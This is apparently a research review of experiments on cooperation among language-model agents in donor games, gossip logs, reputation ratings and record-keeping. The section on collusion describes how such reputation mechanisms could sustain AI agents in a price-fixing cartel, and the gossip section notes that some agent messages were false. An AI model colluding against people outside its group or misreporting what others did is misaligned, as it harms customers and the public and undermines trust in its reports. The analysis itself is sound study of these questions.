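Gemini's result is the easiest to understand. Each punishment destroys 3x units, which can no longer be given away and doubled in later rounds. Its agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and the scale on the plot of its runs shrank from 600 units to 40. They may also have given less to each other, but the paper does not separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether they were enforcing a norm, because only the richest six survive and an agent could also have punished to eliminate a rival.

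Claude's gain is harder to explain. Six pairs playing 12 rounds in each of two games per generation, over ten generations and five runs, make 7,200 encounters. If the percentages cover all of them, Claude's agents punished only about four times. That cannot have raised anyone's holdings by much, especially since the direct effect of punishment is only to destroy units.

The option to punish may have led agents to give more even if no one used it, because the prompt warned them that they could be punished. Mentioning punishment may also simply make Claude treat the game as one about rules and fairness. Cooperation took off in more Claude runs with punishment than without it, but this could easily be luck, because there were only five runs on each side and they differed widely. A version in which agents read about punishment but cannot use it would help separate these explanations. The experiment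 shows that access to punishment can ruin a group whose agents use it freely, but not whether it helps a group that was already cooperating.

### Punishment with assigned strategies

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied punishment by assigning strategies to agents in a diner's dilemma. In this game, a group splits the bill equally, and each agent chooses between a budget meal and a more expensive one that it prefers. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, played in two groups of four. After each meal, they could punish the agents that had ordered the expensive dish.

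The strategies come from a mathematical model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992. Easy-going cooperators always order the budget meal and never punish. Cooperator-punishers also order the budget meal, but they punish agents that order the expensive one. Moralists do the same and also punish agents that fail to punish, which removes the usual advantage of second-order free riders. Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the budget meal from then on.

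After every meal, each agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and switched to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))),

where π_A is its own payoff, π_B is the other agent's and β sets how strongly differences count. With β = 1, an agent copies an equally successful one half the time and one that is ahead by a single point 73% of the time.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes of strategies. When the prompts did not specify the cost of punishment, reluctant cooperators took over in both, in one of them by the second round of meals. When punishers lost 1 point and the agents they punished lost 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators disappeared or dwindled, and moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced them. The 1-to-3 ratio matches the human experiments that Milinski describes. Vallinder and Hughes used a weaker ratio of 1 to 2.

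The study is better evidence about payoffs than about language models. The agents made no errors in following their assigned strategies when choosing meals, so the model mainly carried out rules that people had written. Under those rules, no agent keeps ordering the expensive meal after being punished, so punishment is bound to work once it is frequent enough. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations, one for each combination of starting mix and punishment cost, and they call their findings preliminary. The results suggest that punishment works only if its cost is clearly stated and high enough, which may be one reason why Gemini's frequent punishments did not help its groups.

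### Selection in large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, examined selection with newer models and many more agents. They used three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Instead of playing the donor game, agents play anonymously in groups, and each one sees only how many members cooperated in the previous round. No agent has a reputation, so the results show the effects of selection when there is no record of individual conduct.

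Each model wrote strategies under a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction and then translated them into computer code. The code played the games, which made it practical to simulate 512 users, each with an AI assistant. In every generation, a user compared payoffs with a random peer and could copy that peer's model and instruction, using the same formula as in the diner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

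| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back. In all three games, welfare was lower in large groups.

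The payoffs of the public goods game explain part of this. In a group of n, a contributor gets back 2/n of the unit it puts in, so it loses 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to how the groups form. If half of all users give the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. Those groups do so well that others copy them, even though collective users do worse than the others in mixed groups. A group of 64 practically never consists of collective users alone, so cooperation can't spread this way.

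Newer models did not reproduce the 2024 ranking either. When Willis and colleagues let each model's strategies play among themselves, Gemini was the most robust in the public goods game, where even groups made up entirely of its selfish strategies did well. Claude was the most robust in the collective risk game. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish groups came close to the worst possible result in the public goods game, and under selection its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in groups of 64. We can therefore predict little about how a population of agents will behave from the model's developer alone.

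Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need reputation systems, communication or limits on what agents can do, but they test none of these. It is an open question whether records would restore cooperation at that scale. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation also declined as groups grew and each player saw a smaller share of what the others did. Records also matter less in a group game than in a donor game, because a contributor to a shared pot cannot keep a free rider from taking its share, while a donor can refuse a stingy recipient.

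### When cooperation is collusion

Vallinder and Hughes warn that cooperation is not always desirable. Agents representing competing firms, for example, could cooperate to manipulate prices. The paper leaves open how to build agents that can develop cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against human laws, norms or interests.

The same mechanism would suit a cartel well. A firm that keeps its price high gives up sales and lets its rivals earn more, just as a donor gives up resources to benefit someone else. With a record of who has undercut the agreed price, the other firms could withhold cooperation from that firm, and a strategy that punishes one lapse and then returns to high donations would help the cartel survive a mistake. The donor game has no customers, so it cannot show the harm a cartel does to them. Every unit that a donation creates stays with the 12 agents,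 so their holdings would rise in the same way whether or not the gains came at the expense of people outside the group.

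## Reputation spread by gossip and written ratings

The trace in Vallinder and Hughes's game is always accurate because the software that runs the game writes it. Outside the laboratory, the people who write a record often have a stake in it, as when a buyer reviews a seller. Two research groups have let language-model agents write the record themselves. The ALIGN agents of Zhu and colleagues post messages to a public log. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, in which each agent keeps its own written ratings of the others and passes gossip to one listener at a time. (An MAS is a multi-agent system.)

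### How ALIGN's agents write and read the log

In ALIGN, an actor makes a decision and a witness observes it. The other agents, called the audience, learn about the decision only from what the witness writes. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness, so every report comes from the agent that gained or lost by the decision.

Each agent has an action module, which decides whether to give, and a gossip module, which writes messages. Both modules prompt the same language model. The prompts describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and include its private notes and the whole public log.

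At the start of a round, the donor reads that no other agent will observe its choice directly, but that the recipient will publish a message about it that all future agents can see. The donor then gives or refuses. The recipient sees the choice, picks one of five tones and writes its message. Both agents then add the round to their notes.

A praising message expresses gratitude, and a neutral one sticks to the facts. A complaint conveys mild disappointment, mockery ridicules the donor and criticism condemns it harshly. Messages do not change anyone's points, including the writer's. Zhu and colleagues regard the negative messages as a free form of verbal punishment, but they hurt the donor only if later donors act on them.

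Zhu and colleagues stress that the agents' stated objective does not prescribe cooperation or tracking reputations. Other parts of the prompts come closer, for example by stating that the recipient can use the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. The agents therefore did not have to come up with the idea of reputation themselves.

However, the prompts contain no assessment norm telling recipients which refusals deserve criticism. When an agent refuses a known defector, that same defector describes the refusal. A careful reader could still recognise justified punishment, because the log also contains earlier complaints about the defector. The published measures count all refusals alike, so they do not show whether readers made this distinction.

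### Eight models with and without gossip

In the donation game, the agents' prompts described the game as endless, but the software stopped it after round 36. Zhu and colleagues compared these agents with others that had the same action module and private notes but no log. The prompt told the agents without a log that nobody else would learn what they did.

The same eight models also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which five agents met each other once over ten rounds. Both players in a pair chose at the same time, and each then wrote about the other. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative, averaged over five runs:

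| Model | Type | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, no gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
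| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |

Across the eight models, gossip raised average cooperation from about 6% to 86% in the donation game and from 12% to 65% in the prisoner's dilemma. Without gossip, six of the models never gave anything in the donation game, as the theory predicts for self-interested agents when others will never learn how they behaved.

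In the donation game, the standard errors for Qwen3 and Gemini are 24 and 22 percentage points, about the largest possible for five runs whose results can range from 0% to 100%. Some runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none, so the middling averages probably do not match any single run. This fits the theory, in which universal cooperation and universal refusal are both equilibria.

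Gossip did not always help. In an investment game, one agent could send money to another, the software tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to return. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from investing nothing to investing 70% of its money, but Kimi still invested nothing and Gemini went from 1% to nothing.

### Reading the log and expecting to appear in it

The comparison changes two things at once. Agents with gossip can read what others did, and they know others will read about them.

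DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's agents seem to have given mainly because they expected to be reported. They gave every time in all five runs of the donation game. The first donor in each run gave while the log was still empty, and later donors never had a real refusal to respond to. One donor explained that refusing would save it 1 point now but forfeit the 5 points it could otherwise get each time it was a recipient.

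A Gemini donor refused to give, writing that nothing could later reward or punish its choice. But its prompt had said that the recipient was about to publish a message, which could lead to either. The donor's mistake therefore did not come from a lack of information about its partner.

To separate the effect of expecting to be read about from the effect of reading about others, an experimenter could tell agents that others will read about them but always show them an empty log. ALIGN's agents do respond to the log's content in at least one situation. As reports accumulated about a planted agent that always refused to give, the other agents gave it less and less.

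For most models, the agents' private notes, or reflective memory, mattered less than gossip. When Zhu and colleagues removed these notes, leaving the agents only the current situation and the log, Kimi and Qwen3 stopped giving altogether, while Gemini's rate of giving rose from 60% to 98%. The other five models gave at least 97% of the time.

In another test, the team removed a passage that explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Cooperation fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi and from 94% to 58% for LLaMA, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini. Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither this passage nor reflective memory is a main driver of cooperation. That is roughly true of the average, which was 86% with both, 83% without the passage and 74% without reflective memory. But for the less consistent models, details of the prompt mattered almost as much as whether there was any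 gossip.

### Praise, criticism and a single digit

In the donation game, most models praised donors that gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised it, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. The two groups were closer in the prisoner's dilemma, where Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models used negative tones for 42.6% of defections and chat models for 38.2%. A few messages were false.

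Later donors can still learn from a neutral message that an agent refused, so the wording may not matter much. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. They told all agents in one version that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, and did not explain the digits in the other.

| Model | Free text | Digit with an agreed meaning | Digit without an agreed meaning |
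|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Average | 86% | 77% | 43% |

Average cooperation was 6% without any signal, and a digit with an agreed meaning raised it almost nine-tenths as much as free text did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace gossip, because four models cooperated less with digits than with free text. The evidence for this is weak, since none of the four drops is more than about 1.2 times its standard error and three other models cooperated slightly more with the digit.

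The evidence is much stronger that agents need to agree on what a signal means. Without an agreed meaning, o4-mini dropped from 99% to 20%. One of its donors refused, reasoning that the digits could not bring it future help because nobody had established how to interpret them. The recipient in that round sent a 0 as a warning to others, the meaning that agents in the other version had learned.

Free text avoids this problem because models have already learned what praise and criticism mean in training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they observed may partly depend on this, and that the models may also have learned human assumptions about reputation and punishment. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that ALIGN shows what gossip adds when a model can already reason about social situations, but not whether agents could discover reputation from their payoffs alone. The base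 model therefore contributes to cooperation even where cooperation depends on the log.

### Reviews in a market

Zhu and colleagues also tested ALIGN in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where only the buyers wrote reviews. High quality cost a seller 1 point to produce and low quality cost nothing. A buyer could pay 3 points for a customised product or 1 for a standard one, or refuse to buy. A seller earns the most by supplying low quality to a buyer who pays for customisation, and that buyer gains nothing.

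With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised purchases from 8% to 95%. Both sides earned much more.

With reviews, Kimi's sellers also switched to high quality, which rose from 26% to 99%, but buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time. A seller earns nothing by supplying high quality to a buyer of the standard product. Kimi's sellers earned 0.76 points per round, against 1.05 without reviews, while its buyers' earnings rose from 1.17 to 2.33. The sellers' loss is within the margin of error, but sellers also earned less with three of the other models. In the donor game, every agent is sometimes judged by others and sometimes benefits from their good behaviour, but when one side writes all the reviews, most of the benefit can go to that side.

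The models also behaved inconsistently across games. As a seller, o4-mini supplied high-quality products 82% of the time without reviews, but it never gave anything in the donation game without gossip. GPT-4o Mini was the most generous model in the donation game without gossip, but as a seller it supplied no high-quality products without reviews, and only 13% of its products were high quality with them.

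### Ratings and ties in RepuNet

A RepuNet agent writes an entry about every agent it has met or heard about. Each entry has five parts:

- the rated agent's name and number
- the scenario
- the agent's role in that scenario
- a description in words
- a score from −1 to 1

The scenario and role are included because someone can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. The model is prompted to consider trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence.

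After another meeting with the same partner, the model reads the old entry and an account of the meeting, then writes a replacement. Each agent also writes an entry about itself, estimating how others see it.

After a meeting, an agent can also gossip about its partner to a listener it chooses from its contacts. The listener summarises the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. The rating takes into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip the listener did not believe. The listener then updates its own entry on the agent the gossip was about.

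These entries also determine whom an agent is willing to meet. After a meeting, the agent decides whether to form, keep or cut its tie to the partner. A listener can cut a tie because of gossip, but it cannot form one with an agent it has never met.

Ren and colleagues tested the system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini in three scenarios. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. In an energy scenario, adapted from a field experiment with people, agents decided whether to join a programme that reduced electricity use. In an investment scenario, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds, the investor's money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break its promise.

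### What the ratings and the gossip each contribute

RepuNet combines ratings with gossip, and Ren and colleagues removed each of them separately and then both together. The results for the prisoner's dilemma form a two-by-two table of cooperation rates, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs:

| | With gossip | Without gossip |
|---|---|---|
| With ratings | 93% | 90% |
| Without ratings | 46% | 9% |

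Ratings raised cooperation by 81 percentage points without gossip and by 47 points with it. Gossip added only 3 points when ratings were also available. Without ratings, it added 37 points, but the 46% cooperation rate with gossip alone has a wide margin of error (±21 points). In the other two scenarios, gossip added 2 to 4 points with ratings and about 10 without.

In Ren and colleagues' three scenarios, cooperation was 9%, 19% and 17% without gossip or ratings, and 46%, 29% and 26% with gossip but no ratings. They write that cooperation fell below 20% without the ratings or without the whole system, but this is true only when both gossip and ratings were missing.

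RepuNet's agents with neither part still had an ordinary memory of what they had observed, just as ALIGN's agents without gossip kept their private notes. ALIGN therefore measures the effect of sharing judgments, and RepuNet's version without gossip measures the effect of writing them down in a fixed form. Neither experiment compares agents that remember with agents that do not.

That makes the 90% result surprising, because an agent that rates only partners it has met learns nothing new from the ratings. No information reaches third parties, so indirect reciprocity cannot explain the gain. A short rating may be easier for a model to use than a long list of memories. The rating prompts may also encourage cooperation directly, since they repeatedly ask agents to judge their own trustworthiness and willingness to help. Ren and colleagues did not test these self-ratings separately.

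Gossip may have added little because most of it was praise. Ren and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the gossip in the energy scenario and found that about 90% was positive, in contrast to human gossip. The agents that others gossiped about most had better reputations. But about 85% of agents joined the programme, so even impartial gossip would have been mostly positive. The classifier measured only tone, not whether the praise was deserved. Still, if agents rarely gossip about bad behaviour, their listeners get little warning of it.

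### Agents that start out altruistic

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet depends on seeding the population with altruistic agents. In each scenario, half of the 20 agents were described as self-interested and half as altruistic. Some descriptions were very specific, such as that of an altruist in the energy scenario who was eager to look into joining the programme the experiment was about.

All four versions presumably used the same 20 characters, so the altruists among them cannot account for the difference in results. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 93% with the full system but 9% without ratings or gossip, so even the altruists must have mostly stopped cooperating when both were removed. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time under the full system, even if the altruists never defected.

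The objection is stronger when applied to how the groups started. Half the agents were willing to cooperate from the beginning, which gave agents good partners to find and reward. Ren and colleagues did not test a population of purely self-interested agents. ALIGN's agents were all self-interested and many still cooperated, but ALIGN differs from RepuNet in too many other ways to settle the question.

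The two systems also show that a model's cooperation rate without gossip or ratings depends on the game, the prompt and the stage of play, so a baseline is valid only for the setup in which it was measured. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time in ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma without gossip, but 9% of the time in RepuNet's without ratings or gossip. In ALIGN, each agent chose only four times and never met the same partner twice. In RepuNet, agents played until the cooperation rate had settled, some of their partners were openly selfish, and the payoffs were different.

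### Choosing partners

A more serious problem is that RepuNet lets agents choose whom they meet, so an agent that uses the record to avoid bad partners benefits more immediately than it would through indirect reciprocity.

In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that plans to cooperate gets 3 points with a cooperator and none with a defector, so consulting the ratings benefits it in the next round. In the donor game, consulting the record benefits a donor only if later donors judge it by whom it refused. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can also avoid a defector without an assessment norm to excuse it, because it doesn't have to refuse the defector help and then defend that decision.

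Ren and colleagues show how ties developed in one run of each scenario. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those with bad reputations became isolated. Agents within a cluster could meet the same partners repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may have sustained much of the cooperation. If the cooperation rate counts only choices that agents made, isolation may also have raised it without changing anyone's behaviour, because isolated defectors would have made fewer choices.

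The four versions of RepuNet cannot separate these effects, because agents formed ties in all of them. It would help to keep the ratings and gossip but assign partners at random, with no pair meeting twice, as ALIGN does. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) treats partner selection as a separate mechanism for cooperation and cites experiments in which human groups cooperated more readily when members could change their connections. Partner choice may protect agents well in practice, but it makes RepuNet's results weak evidence of indirect reciprocity.

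### How far gossip travels

The two systems also differ in who hears the gossip. Every agent in ALIGN reads the same log, but in RepuNet two agents can hold opposite opinions of a third without knowing it. Such disagreement can undermine cooperation, as it does among observers that apply stern judging. Wu cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if individuals' opinions are statistically independent, and points to gossip as a way to bring opinions closer together.

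Wu varied the reach of gossip among agents that learn by reinforcement rather than language models. Each agent forms opinions between −1 and 1 from what it sees, using a fixed rule about which actions are good or bad. It then averages its opinions with those of all agents within a set distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, an unlimited distance shares them with everybody, and intermediate distances work like word of mouth.

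Averaging spreads information but also dilutes it. Suppose A has seen D behave badly and holds an opinion of D of −0.9, while B and C have never seen D and hold an opinion of 0. If the three average their opinions, each ends up at −0.3. B and C now have some warning about D, but A has become less sure of what it saw.

Agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups that changed at random, and a game called Harvest, in which they collect apples that stop regrowing where too many are taken. Wu found that the reach of gossip affected cooperation in both games, and that in Harvest sharing reputations increased rewards and made agents more peaceful. But the rewards the agents learned from also included their own reputations, so a good reputation was valuable to them even if nobody treated them better because of it. In ALIGN, a good reputation benefits an agent only through what later donors give.

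## How much of a stranger's past an agent should see

A record can go further back into the stranger's own past, or it can include the past conduct of the agents the stranger dealt with and of those agents' earlier partners. The second is better in theory, because a reader can recognise justified punishment only if it knows what sort of partner the stranger refused. But a model also has to make sense of everything in its prompt. Vallinder and Hughes kept their trace to three steps partly because the models they tried informally could not use a full history, which they call a "firehose of information".

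### Cutting the trace to one step

In Vallinder and Hughes's trace, each step after the first is a donation by another agent, so the donor sees only one of the recipient's own decisions, however long the trace is.

When Vallinder and Hughes cut the trace from three steps to a single decision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups still became more cooperative over the generations, but less so than before. Claude's runs differed so much from each other that some of this smaller increase could be due to chance. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the increase disappeared, though it was already weak with three steps.

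Vallinder and Hughes offer two explanations. The longer trace may allow more complex norms because it contains second-order information, or it may tell donors more about how generous the group is, which gives them a benchmark for their own donations. The printed strategies fit the second explanation better, since none of them excuses a justified refusal. Replacing the second and third steps with donations by two randomly chosen agents would test the second explanation, because donors would keep their sample of the group but lose the context of the recipient's decision.

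A longer trace can also reduce the effect of a single refusal. Under Claude's generation 1 strategy of averaging the trace, one refusal halves later donations in that chain. With a one-step trace, the next donor would see only the refusal and give the minimum of 10%, and every later donor in the chain would copy that.

By generation 10, Claude's strategies relied much less on the extra steps. The three printed strategies from generation 1 give all three donations equal weight, while those from generation 10 put 76%, 85% and 90% of the weight on the recipient's own donation. The 76% strategy also adds 19 percentage points each time. Even with only the recipient's donation as input, it would return to its cap of 89% within five rounds of a refusal. The longer trace may therefore have mattered most in the early generations, before such strategies existed.

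### Four games with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues extended records in both directions and tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They instructed every agent in the prompt to maximise its own points, and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on to keep the models from recognising a famous game.

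The agents played four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The public goods game has three players, and the software multiplies their contributions by 1.5. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points; otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over another $4, and its partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

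In the version with records, agents get new random partners every round and see the results of those partners' last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues call this Reputation−, and here it counts as a first-order record. In Reputation+, the higher-order version, agents also see the earlier matches of those partners' opponents, and of those opponents' opponents, within the same three rounds. Agents read in the prompt that another round will follow with probability 0.8, but the game runs for a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiments, and later rounds have less weight.

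Direct reciprocity is still possible when agents are paired at random, because they can meet again. In Tewolde and colleagues' sample prompt, an agent meets the same numbered opponent it played in the previous round. The records in these games therefore sometimes include an agent's own past dealings with its partner.

Tewolde and colleagues rescale the average payoff so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. They report only the averages over the four games in this form, but the same rescaling works for each game:

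| Game | No mechanism | First-order records | Higher-order records | Same partners throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Records helped much less than keeping the same partners. Agents did better still when they could let a mediator choose for them (a score of 0.70) or sign contracts that paid players for certain actions (0.80).

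The increase from 0.07 to 0.32 can't be attributed to records alone, because agents without a mechanism played a single game, while the version with records added both later rounds and information about earlier ones.

The averages also combine different kinds of behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices. In the traveler's dilemma, the average payoff is the lower of the two numbers, so one player can bring down the score for both. In the trust game, the total payoff depends only on whether the investor hands over the money. If the investor does, the pair has 20 points between them whether or not the partner shares. A trust score of 0.67 therefore shows that investors were willing to invest, but not whether their partners repaid them.

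### Do higher-order records do harm?

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that higher-order information, or their wording of it, did more harm than good. Scores were higher with first-order records in all four games, but the trust game accounts for almost two-thirds of the average gap.

The prisoner's dilemma gives more evidence, because Tewolde and colleagues repeated it with different numbers of visible rounds and different continuation probabilities. Since the average payoff in this game is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, their results translate directly into cooperation rates (with later rounds counting for less):

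| Rounds shown | Continuation probability | First-order records | Higher-order records | Same partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 49% | 54% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 42% | 41% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 54% | 47% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 32% | 41% | 84% |

Across the five settings, cooperation averaged 44% with either kind of record. Higher-order records led to more cooperation in two settings, and first-order records did in the other three. The prisoner's dilemma results therefore give no good reason to prefer either kind.

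One plausible reason that higher-order records did not help is their length. With three rounds of history, an agent given first-order records reads three of its own results and three of its partner's. In higher-order records, each result also includes the opponent's earlier results, along with their histories, so the number of results per player is 1 for one round, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. With three rounds, the agent reads 14 results instead of six, and many of the 14 repeat the same match from the other side. By comparison, Vallinder and Hughes's trace contains only three donations.

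The higher-order records were also too short for the norm that theory recommends. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can survive under a version of simple standing. To apply this norm accurately, a player needs the full history back to the first round, when everyone counts as good. With three rounds, a player can see that an agent defected on someone who had defected earlier, but may not see whether that earlier defection was justified. The agents therefore had to read much more text and still lacked some of the information they needed to make use of it.

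### Shorter histories and shorter futures

Tewolde and colleagues report that agents with records cooperated more when fewer rounds were visible and when the continuation probability was lower. They call this counterintuitive, because a lower chance of future rounds should weaken the incentive to keep a good record.

With both kinds of record, cooperation was highest with two visible rounds, but slightly higher with four than with three. Individual models varied much more. With higher-order records, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.89 points per round with two rounds shown, 1.09 with three and 1.80 with four. The theory doesn't predict this pattern, and Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination only three times, so much of it is probably noise. Cooperation with the same partners also varied by nine points across the settings, though they consider it insensitive to both the kind of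 record and the number of visible rounds.

There is still good reason to expect shorter first-order records to help. Suppose agents cooperate only with partners whose visible record contains no defection. If an agent defects once by accident, every partner that sees this in its record defects in response. Those partners' own records then show a defection but not the reason for it. Each defection leads to one more if records show one round, but to three more if they show three rounds, and each of those can lead to another three. The models behaved somewhat like this, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

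The continuation probability had a clearer effect with first-order records, where cooperation fell from 54% at 0.7 to 32% at 0.9. With higher-order records, cooperation fell from 47% to 36% and then rose to 41%. Theory does not strictly rule out these results, because if everyone knows the full history, cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium, though it is not guaranteed, at any continuation probability of at least 0.5. All three values meet that condition.

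The scoring method may explain part of the trend. The software uses the continuation probability to weight each round's score, not to stop the game at random. The first round makes up about 30% of the total score when that probability is 0.7, but only about 10% when it is 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then declines, the score will be higher at 0.7 even if the agents behave identically. Publishing cooperation rates round by round would show how much of the trend comes from the agents' behavior.

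### Good records and empty records

The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. This looks like a failure of indirect reciprocity, since partners with a good record should get more help than partners with none.

But partners lack a history only in the first round, so comparing them with partners who have one also compares the first round with all later ones. In later rounds, agents may have met defectors and become more cautious with everyone. To test whether agents treat a good record as worse than none, an experimenter would have to bring in a newcomer later in the game or give agents a ready-made record at the start.

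The agents' written reasoning suggests that good records had little influence on them. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' reasons into 15 categories. Agents occasionally cited reciprocity when they kept the same partners, but not when they changed partners and had records. Instead, agents with records expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases. They seem to have been more ready to defect because of a bad record than to cooperate because of a good one.

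Tewolde and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment in which people gave more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. As they note, that experiment tested upstream reciprocity, so it provides little evidence about how people read a stranger's record.

### Why the evolutionary result leaves out records

Tewolde and colleagues also report that cooperation increases when successful models spread. They start with equal shares of the six models, increase the share of those that earn more, and repeat this 1,000 times. The score rises from 0.59 to 0.99 for agents that keep the same partners, and to about 1.00 with mediators or contracts.

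This calculation does not cover records. It needs a table of what each model earns against every combination of other models, which Tewolde and colleagues can measure once and reuse as the population changes. When agents see records and are randomly rematched, what an agent earns from a partner depends on how that partner behaved with everyone else and how everyone else behaved with the agent. If defectors become rarer, the records change and the old payoffs no longer apply. Testing selection would require replaying the games for each new mix of models.

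The answer may not be the same as for the other mechanisms. Vallinder and Hughes combined selection with records, and the outcome varied between models and even between runs of the same model.

### Longer memories of the same partner

Two further studies from 2026 varied memory length, but in both, agents remembered their own dealings with the same partners. The studies therefore test direct reciprocity, and only some of their findings are relevant to strangers' records.

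In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open models in four games and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the history grew longer. But some history was usually better than none. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 0% of the time with no history, 75% with two rounds and 4% with 80.

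The most relevant test separates the length of the history from its content. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of a trust game in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone cannot explain its earlier decline. But the invented rounds both removed bad evidence and added 78 examples of good behaviour, so length might still reduce cooperation if the added text were neutral.

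This suggests that the number of old refusals in a stranger's record may matter more than the number of rounds it covers. An agent with a long, clean record might do well, while other agents might keep penalizing one that refused a few partners long ago. A short record leaves out those old refusals, but it also leaves out older defections that earned an agent its bad reputation, so a defector that behaves well for two or three rounds can start exploiting strangers again.

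Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama 4 Scout with the shorter history cooperated 28 percentage points more than its partner. Both had played the same rounds, so the gap must come from how many of those rounds each could see. Two agents reading a public log could likewise judge a stranger differently if one read only the latest entries.

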